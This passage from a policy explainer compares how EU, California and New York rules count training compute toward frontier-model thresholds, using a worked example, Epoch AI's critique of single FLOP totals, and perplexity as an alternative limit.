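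This definition is much less detailed than the EU guidelines and doesn't mention experiments, synthetic data or reward models. A developer could argue that experiments are separate from the "original training run", but computing *for* that run might include generating the data it uses. The reference to reinforcement learning is clearer. Leaving out rollouts would be hard to justify, since reinforcement learning can't work without them.

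If a customer fine-tunes a model that already took more than 10²⁶ operations, the new model's total under this definition could include the original run. But California defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a small fine-tuning job probably doesn't make the customer a frontier developer.

An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *SB 1047*, the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this threshold did not depend on how much compute the original training run used.

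### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments, generates private synthetic data, pre-trains a model, and then improves it with reinforcement learning. A customer later fine-tunes the model for its own use. The figures in this example are invented.

| Work | FLOP | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1 × 10²⁶ | no | probably not |
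| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | unclear |
| Pre-training | 7 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including rollouts | 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes |
| Developer's total | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ with synthetic data |
| Customer's fine-tuning | 1 × 10²¹ | under the one-third rule | probably only towards the customer's own total |

The model is far above the EU threshold, and pre-training alone would have put it there. In California and New York, the model is 10% above the threshold if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, and 10% below if it doesn't. Another round of reinforcement learning with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put the model above the threshold either way, by raising the total to at least 1.05 × 10²⁶.

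If the developer published its synthetic data, the EU total would fall to 9 × 10²⁵, even though the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the web. That reason is weak when the developer generated the data itself, but the exclusion still applies.

The threshold for the customer is a third of the original model's EU total, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 37,000 times as much as the customer used. If the developer kept its compute secret and the customer couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as high. A modification using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then make the customer a provider, but not if the developer had published its figure.

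If another company trains a smaller model on this model's answers, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 1 × 10²⁴ to generate the answers, the smaller model's EU total is 9 × 10²⁴. This is just below the threshold, because the larger model's training doesn't count. The smaller model may still be much more capable than other models with the same total.

### The case against a single total

All these rules give FLOP from every phase equal weight. Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter argue that this can badly underestimate a model's capability. Total compute was a reasonable guide to capability when pre-training made up 90 to 99% of it, but reasoning training now adds much more capability per FLOP, at least when it starts from a strong base model.

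Epoch AI's main example compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

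The example probably overstates the effect of training, because o1-high also uses more compute to think before it answers. Science and mathematics questions also suit reinforcement learning particularly well, since software can easily check the answers. Even so, a developer could stay below a threshold by doing less pre-training and more reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's earlier illustration, a tenth of the pre-training plus the same post-training matched the larger model. At that rate, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶.

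A threshold could give reinforcement learning compute a higher weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, because the gain from each FLOP depends on the base model, the tasks and the quality of the scoring. Tools such as web search can also make a model more capable without any extra training.

The main reply is that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI accepts that compute has advantages for this purpose. Developers allocate most of it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and it allows comparisons between companies. The most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most compute.

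This reply works better for the EU than for California or New York. In the EU, a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The American definitions use a fixed threshold. A first filter can still work if it causes some unnecessary checks, but it fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody looks further.

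### A limit based on prediction

A limit could also depend on what a model has learned instead of the compute used to train it. One possible measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.28, as in the scaling-law example, gives a perplexity of about 9.8. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Unlike a FLOP total, perplexity reflects improvements in data and architecture. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as the smaller Olmo 3 model with fewer tokens, so the two models would count the same under a perplexity limit but differently under a compute threshold.

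However, a perplexity limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The perplexity of the hypothetical model above would depend mostly on its 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. Its 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning could make it much better at mathematics or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore stop pre-training and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning. A FLOP total does count that compute, though it may give it too little weight.

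A perplexity limit could still slow progress indirectly, because it would restrict the base models that developers could start from. Cursor found that reinforcement learning works better from a base model with a lower loss.
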